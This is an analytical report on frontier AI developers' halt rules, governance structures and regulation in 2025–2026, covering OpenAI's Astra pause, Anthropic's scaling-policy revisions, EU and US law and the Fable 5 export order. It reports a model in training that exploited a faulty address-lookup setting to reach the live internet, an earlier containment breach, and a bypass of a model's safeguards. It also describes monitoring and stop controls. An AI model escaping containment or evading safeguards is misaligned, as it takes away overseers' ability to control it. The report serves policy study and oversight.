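OpenAI presented the episode as its framework working as intended. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment. Axios took the remark as a sign that Astra was misaligned, although OpenAI later called Astra its most aligned model. In the same month, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

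Forlini wrote that the new protocols were difficult to judge while OpenAI had yet to publish a full technical account of the July breach. The Astra decision supports the complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the standard for safeguards is vague, since OpenAI could call its safeguards sufficient without having stated in advance what "sufficient" meant.

A similar dispute arose in February. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which triggered the High threshold for cyberattack, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the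 safety report released with the model. As with Astra, OpenAI decided what an unclear rule meant while the answer affected a particular model.

### After the release

OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that on 29 September the company issued guidelines for reinforcement learning and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. The guidelines recommend tamper-proof records of agents' activity and live monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. They do not cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's November post on managing risk covers both, but it describes the company's practices and does not replace the 2025 rule.

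On 20 September, after the new controls were in place, a model in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Network isolation had failed again, but this time OpenAI noticed while the training run was still under way. This is stronger evidence that the monitoring works than the replay of the July incident, because the engineers had not designed the system around this escape.

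The pause in training and testing that followed lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The article also reports that OpenAI has built a central control that can stop a research job's model from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. The control works through the systems that run the models, so research teams do not have to build their own off switches.

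The 2025 framework ties its halt to a model's capability level, so it did not require the 11-day stop or the two-week pause after the July breach, both of which followed containment failures. A regulator that wants developers to stop in such cases would need a separate trigger, such as a model in training gaining unauthorised internet access, whatever its risk level.

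## Who decides, and how firmly the rules bind the developer

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause work on Astra, when to restart it and when the safeguards were good enough for release. How firmly a halt rule binds a company depends on who can stop a release, who can overrule that decision and who can change the rule.

### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI gave the technical work to a Preparedness team, which tested models, forecast risks and reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards, then can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower terms. OpenAI's "leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and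 review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

Anthropic's arrangement, which the table also covers, comes from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Who | Power to stop a release | Who can overrule a stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing staff | None; they report results | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | None; it can only advise against release | Leadership |
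| OpenAI's leadership | Full | The board |
| OpenAI's board | Full, if it chooses to step in | Nobody in the company |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Full | The policy names nobody |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Their approval is required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models | The policy names nobody |

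OpenAI's advisory group cannot delay a release by withholding its advice, or "filibuster" in the framework's wording, because leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership chooses whether to reappoint them. Short terms bring in new people, but they give little protection to a member who often objects.

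The board is formally a stronger check, but OpenAI can release a model without its approval. Directors have to learn of a problem and step in, possibly within days. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, so leadership would find it hard to overrule the group without staff noticing. Outsiders might not notice, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release but not the group's advice.

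### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree. They then send their decision and the supporting Risk Report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

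The policy in force from May 2025 required Anthropic to share deployment decisions with the board and the Trust before acting on them. The 2026 policy requires the two officers to share such decisions "promptly" after approving a Risk Report. These reports appear every three to six months, not with each new model, so customers may be using a model before the directors see a full report on it. However, Anthropic publishes a shorter analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

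Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their criticisms, normally within 30 days. They cannot block a release, and Anthropic does not have to wait for their findings.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company would make a model that had reached a critical capability level generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. The framework's examples of bodies that could approve response plans included the company's AGI Safety Council. An internal committee may be harder to pressure than one executive, but the framework did not specify which committee would make a given decision or who could overrule it.

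Changing the rules is harder at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, a change goes through the same process as a release. The advisory group recommends it and leadership decides, but the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's leadership can therefore rewrite the halt rule meant to restrain it unless the board intervenes.

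### How a company can loosen a halt

OpenAI can end a halt by judging its safeguards sufficient, a standard it leaves vague. Anthropic's standard is similarly vague. Its policy calls for a "strong argument" that risk is contained, and the company concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

A company also has discretion earlier, when it classifies a model, and can avoid a halt by concluding that the model has not reached the level that triggers one. The evidence often supports more than one classification. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such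 studies end.

Anthropic responded to this uncertainty in biology by adding safeguards. It made a closer call in February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which outsiders could check.

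A company can also rewrite the rule. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter deadline had led to rushed tests, which is plausible. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Both changes may have been sensible, but each relaxed a rule when Anthropic was finding it hard to meet or was about to apply it.

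OpenAI made a larger change of this kind when it removed persuasion from its list of tracked hazards. It argued that much of the problem needed a society-wide response. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an online commentary, replies that no such response could cope with persuasion at the Critical level OpenAI had described in 2023, and that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem.

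A narrow meaning of "deployment" can leave some uses of a model outside the rule. For a model rated High for cyberattack, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale" internal deployment, but it does not say how large that is. A team could gradually expand a small trial without reaching an obvious point at which the rule applies. Once Anthropic determines that an internal model is unusually risky, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but its staff may have been using the model for weeks by then.

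### Lower safeguards when a rival has none

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its requirements if it can confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support the claim that they are.

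The effect of relaxing safeguards on total risk depends on whether attackers switch to the rival's model. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attackers and a rival's stop 50%. If all attackers use the rival's model, OpenAI could relax its safeguards to 90% without changing the total risk. But if half use only OpenAI's model, perhaps because it is more capable or they already have accounts, relaxing the safeguards would raise the share of all attackers who succeed from 25.5% to 30%.

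OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase. If five successive changes each raised the risk by 5%, a company could judge each one too small to matter, even though together they would raise the risk by about 28%. To prevent this, the company should compare the risk after each change with the original level.

OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which limits how far it can weaken them. But if the least careful developer weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI may do the same, provided it still meets the other conditions. The public announcement is the most useful of the three conditions, since governments and competitors at least learn from it that the standard has fallen. It would be more useful if OpenAI had to announce the change some weeks before it took effect, while others could still object.

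### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same year, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

The company planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It set its warning tests to trigger before the dangerous level, aiming for a margin equal to a sixfold increase. If a model passed the warning point just after one test, its effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next, so the model should still be short of the dangerous level.

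If a warning came before the necessary protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, the company would write a better one, update the policy and continue. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would keep training paused until it had defined that level and put in place the containment measures it requires. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

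Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to test its procedure for pausing. It refused to excuse its own risks by pointing to other companies' models. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

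By May 2025 Anthropic had already weakened its pause commitment to account for rivals. Under a footnote in its policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that it would be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic kept the rest of the commitment, under which it would not train an equally or more capable model until it could properly secure the one it had.

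### What replaced the promise in February 2026

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the strictest measures are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It promises to publish Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, but describes the goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, not "hard commitments".

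Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | When a delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like Anthropic's | It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When it has that argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
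| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | It will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good | When it matches or exceeds them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it | It does not promise to delay |

The table does not cover the most awkward case, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no specific duty to wait in that case, even though commercial pressure to continue is likely to be greatest then. The evidence requirements also weigh against a delay, because Anthropic is free to go ahead when it is uncertain about competitors. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had to add safeguards when it could not show that a model was below a threshold.

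"Highly capable" is also a narrow term, covering only models that reach Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Under the July 2026 definition, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI has roughly doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. A model that could help create a new biological weapon but fell short of this threshold would not trigger either promise to delay. Anthropic would still apply the safeguards in its own plan, and in April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. By July it had said it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments did not cover.

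### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action in the United States was slow. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited RAND's highest security level for model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable states and which RAND called "currently not possible".

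Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is a fair defence of admitting the problem openly but a weaker one of dropping the pause, because in its 2023 policy Anthropic had anticipated that some safeguards might need research breakthroughs and had promised to wait for them. Its own review also found that the ASL-3 safeguards, the strictest it had put into practice, had been feasible at reasonable cost, so the revision responded to difficulties it expected later.

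thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. If other companies draw the same conclusion, the damage could extend beyond Anthropic, since part of the purpose of the original policy was to encourage them to make similar promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute that studies AI governance, shares the worry that others will use the revision as an excuse. But it prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that the company will not keep.

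The dispute resumed in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the unilateral pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so the number is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of agreement on when a company should stop.

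### Scores for twelve frameworks

In a December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, had already tried to measure how firm such promises were. They scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the whole process. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the researchers' reasoning and a suggested improvement.

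Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best practices would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero.

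The researchers wanted each company to commit to pausing development or deployment if it could not achieve the controls it needed. Most frameworks instead left pausing to the company's discretion. METR counted eight of twelve frameworks with conditions for halting development in the same month, but a framework can include such conditions and still leave the company free not to halt.

Anthropic's 34% score is for the policy it had before February 2026. The new version might gain points for its Risk Reports and outside reviews and lose points for its weaker pause, but the old score can't be used to judge whether it is better overall.

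Scoring documents has other limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. A company may do more or less than it has written down. The scores measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and assigning them involves judgment. The benchmark is based on the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, and some of the same people worked on both. A company that managed its risks well in a different way could therefore score poorly. The scores are much more useful for finding specific gaps, such as a missing auditor, than for deciding which company is safest.

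### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic argues against unilateral pauses because total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies stop while careless ones continue, it says, the careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

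A calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose a pause would cut the chance that the leading company's model causes a catastrophe from 2% to 0.5%, but if a less careful rival overtook the company during the pause, the risk from the rival's model would rise from 3% to 5%. The pause would lower the leader's risk by 1.5 percentage points and raise the rival's by 2 points multiplied by the chance of being overtaken, so it would be worthwhile unless that chance exceeded 75%. If being overtaken would raise the rival's risk by 10 points instead of 2, the pause would be worthwhile only if the chance was below 15%.

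Competition is therefore a better reason to keep a unilateral halt short than to rule one out. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and although the company complained about the burden, it still released Astra in September. This is some evidence that a leading developer can withstand a brief halt, but it is weak evidence about a year-long halt, which a company might need if a safeguard required new research.

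The argument is also weaker for releases than for training. A company that trains a model but withholds it from the public can still study it, use it for safety research and keep its technical lead. Withholding the model costs the company revenue, but it makes the world less safe only if that money would have paid for safety work or if a more dangerous product takes the model's place.

Companies making this argument also benefit from it, because each can point to the others as a reason to continue. All of them may then take risks that none would have chosen if it could have relied on the rest to stop.

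### Proposals for stopping together

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a way for developers to halt together. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. The developers then analyse the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

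The proposal has four versions. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In another, developers agree in advance on the conditions for a pause. In a third, a single auditor runs the tests for all developers, which would let them respond to a danger without showing each other their models. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Any private agreement must comply with antitrust law, because competitors that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel.

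Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a limited form of coordination. If every leading company made the same promise and could see the others' safeguards, each would have a reason to stay careful. But Anthropic wants strong evidence about all relevant competitors. With an independent 80% chance of getting convincing evidence about each of four competitors, it would have only about a 41% chance of getting it about all four. A shared auditor would help more than further promises, since outsiders can see a product launch but usually not a training run.

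In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause. A fixed wait is easy to verify and affects competitors equally, but it could end before the safeguards are ready. It would work better as a minimum, with a safety condition the developer must also meet.

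### Designing a halt that will hold

A developer should set its triggers for a halt before it knows which model will reach them. It should publish the test, the score that starts a halt and the work that has to stop, and apply those terms to the next model even if it has since thought of better ones. An exception for a faulty test is reasonable, but someone who is not responsible for the launch should approve it. Containment failures need a separate trigger.

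Independent reviewers need the power to keep a stop in place. Suppose three reviewers each have a 70% chance of spotting a serious flaw in the safety case, and they judge independently. If any one of them can block a release, they will stop about 97% of the flawed ones, compared with 78% if they decide by majority. But if each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound releases, a single veto would block about 27% of them and a majority vote about 3%. A company could get much of the benefit of both rules by letting any reviewer impose a short hold and requiring a majority to extend it.

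Reviewers who read the same report and answer to the same chief executive will tend to make the same mistakes. At least one reviewer should therefore come from outside the company, with access to the underlying evidence and a contract that the chief executive cannot end alone. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers, which exclude people with a financial interest in the company, are a good model, but they lack a requirement to wait for the reviewers' answer before release.

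Companies have put less emphasis on rehearsals. In 2025, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous attacks on its own safeguards. Those attacks test whether safeguards work, but not whether a manager will stop an expensive training run. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to run exercises for incidents that included a training pause, but the 2026 versions contain no such promise. A useful drill would measure how long it takes to reach someone with authority, find every copy of the model and stop the work. The finance team should take part too, because a company is unlikely to choose a three-month delay it cannot afford.

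A halt also needs a stated condition for resuming, and that condition should depend on the danger that caused the halt. Under Anthropic's current policy, a delay can end because the company has lost its lead, even if the model is no safer. A firmer rule would name the safeguards that have to work, the test results that would show they work, and the person outside the project who has to confirm those results. If the company wants to resume for competitive reasons before meeting that condition, its board should have to vote on the exception and publish it before work restarts.

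## What regulators require and what they can order

Law can make a developer's halt rule harder to abandon, and legislators have tried three approaches. A disclosure law requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A risk-limit law requires the developer to keep risk acceptable, whatever its framework contains. A stop power lets a public authority block a model or have it withdrawn. California and New York chose disclosure, and the European Union uses all three. The US federal government has no such statute written for AI models, but in June 2026 it used export rules to take two models offline.

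Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that scores above 70 on a hacking test. Its new model scores 65 but breaks into a well-defended bank in a separate trial. Under a disclosure law, the company has kept its promise and may release the model. Under a risk limit, it must add safeguards or delay the release, although outsiders may never learn whether it complied. An authority with a stop power could intervene if it heard about the trial in time.

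### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly those whose advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Because the presumption is based on training compute, a developer cannot avoid it by testing the model less.

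The developer must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Act does not name any capability that would bar a model from release. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that refuses, as Meta did, must show compliance another way.

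The Code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer defines measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable given the model's safeguards. That decision must include a safety margin for testing that doesn't bring out the model's full capabilities, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that fail.

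For example, a developer might set risk tiers at scores of 40, 60 and 80 on a hacking test, with stronger safeguards at each. Suppose a new model scores 52. If the developer thinks its testers may have missed 6 points and expects better prompting to add 5 more, it should prepare for a score of 63 and apply the safeguards for the 60 tier.

A signatory may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards or withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and assess the risk again before continuing. This rule is broader than the ones most companies wrote for themselves, because it covers development and use as well as release.

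The Code's weakness is that each company still chooses its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable. The Code does not set a minimum safety margin or the numerical tolerance that Campos and colleagues want regulators to set. A signatory must justify its choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It sends the office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. The developer can release the model without waiting for the office to approve the report.

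### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a developer comply with certain duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may request safeguards only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal does not repeat that condition, but EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect strong evidence for the harsher step.

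These requests are effectively orders, because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, the maximum is about 11 days' revenue.

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* says that they apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that refusing a request for information is itself punishable. In an FAQ, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice and says that the AI Office may use its formal powers if these are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that if a developer offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding. By early December 2026, the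 Commission did not appear to have publicly restricted or withdrawn any model.

Starting with dialogue makes sense when a regulator knows less about a model than its developer does, but it is slow when the model may already be dangerous. A regulator that began with a discussion about Astra could easily still have been asking questions on launch day.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the main duties require a large developer to publish a framework with its capability thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, review it every year, and publish any changes within 30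 days. The developer also must not lie about catastrophic risks from its models or about whether it follows its framework.

SB 53 does not order developers to halt deployment and gives no state official the power to block a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but the final text of March 2026 left it out. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also dropped third-party audits.

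| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Halt | Only if the developer's own framework promises one | Only if the developer's own framework promises one |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours |
| Internal use | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months | Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved |
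| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Both laws can still make a voluntary halt enforceable, because they require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The Midas Project used this argument in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which accused OpenAI of breaking California law. Disputes under a disclosure law are likely to be about the meaning of the developer's own wording, as this one was.

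The same duty gives companies a reason to make vague promises, since a company that says only that it "may consider" pausing can hardly break the law by continuing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on laws that require developers to publish and implement safety frameworks. If that becomes the standard approach, regulators will need to specify what a framework must contain, including at least one clear condition for stopping.

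California's penalties are too small to determine whether a company holds back a major product. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the stricter duties cover, has daily revenue above the maximum penalty for one violation. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits probably affect that decision more.

California's definition of a reportable incident also leaves gaps. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and stolen weights or loss of control if they cause injury or death. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke out of its sandbox and entered another company's systems without hurting anyone might not qualify, even though this is the kind of early warning most useful to a regulator.

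### One compliance document for two laws

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI says it applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

The newer document covers harmful manipulation because the EU Code requires signatories to assess that risk. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list of tracked hazards and chosen to handle it elsewhere. The two categories don't match exactly, but this is a fairly clear case of regulation widening what a developer has to examine.

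Having two documents also makes it unclear which commitments are legally binding. California requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, but OpenAI's rule on halting Critical models is in its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke that rule, it might argue that only its governance framework was binding. A regulator could settle this in advance by requiring each company to list every document that contains its commitments and state which ones the law covers.

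### China

China requires companies to register some AI services before offering them to the public. Under rules from 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In an opinion piece, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. The rules do not apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China, so they would not restrict internal use of a dangerous model.

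The standards committee TC260 gives companies guidance on how to organise an emergency response, but this guidance is not a law with fixed capability thresholds for a halt.

### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which calls for voluntary government testing of powerful models before release. It directs agencies to build a classified set of cyber tests and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that designation. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners, and can help select those partners.

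The designation depends on cyber capability alone, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security argues that the administration could lawfully have created such a system only by relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and the order does not rely on an existing statute.

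The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline to participate, that agencies might define covered models too narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the danger. It adds that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems a target. These concerns are reasonable for the order as written, but ten days after the signing, another part of the government used a compulsory power.

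### How two Anthropic models went offline

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported that the order applied inside the United States as well as abroad. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

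The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work that Anthropic had tried to block. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the researchers had shown. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they were right, removing Fable did little to slow attackers and took a tool away from defenders. The government did not publicly describe a specific threat, so outsiders cannot compare its evidence with Anthropic's. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

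The existence of a single bypass is a poor test of whether a model should stay on the market. The UK AI Security Institute bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, so a regulator that withdrew every model with a known bypass might have to withdraw all of them. The regulator should also consider how much dangerous help the bypass provides, how long it takes to find, and whether the developer can close it quickly.

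The legal basis was also doubtful. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's prompt is probably not a release, because the user never sees the weights, design or source code. The agency that administers the rules had classed cloud computing as a service they don't cover, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

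The government could answer that access amounts to release because a rival can use distillation to copy a model's abilities from its answers. But the export rules do not treat handing over object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as this kind of release, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. The essay considers distillation a similar case. It also notes that the department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, while its order applied to all foreign nationals. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

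The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement a week later. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June, which said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that global access to Fable had returned by 1 July. The Atlantic Council reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos stayed limited to approved US organisations.

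These terms came from private negotiation, so other developers cannot tell how to avoid or end a similar order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. The government did not establish that this model needed to be offline, though it showed that it could take a model offline within hours.

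### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default but considered it the best way to reach a wider release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

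Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process became voluntary "in name only" because every developer had just seen what could happen to a company that resisted. The sequence of events supports this argument, though the think tank opposes much of the administration's agenda. OpenAI delayed a commercial launch by 12 days to comply with a request it had no formal duty to accept.

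The administration reportedly finished the framework for covered models in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October Lawfare article by the analyst who wrote the think tank's paper, listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may still share models with other governments. If they may not, the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra, could lose similar access.

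Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could check claims that the public now has to take on trust, but if the standards stay secret, outsiders will not know what passing an audit means.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who tests models and on whether developers are free to release a model until someone objects.

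| Bill | Who tests or assesses | Who can block a model | What justifies blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations licensed by the government | The commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk", in the July version |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, by withholding approval | The developer has not obtained approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; it also has to meet government safety standards |

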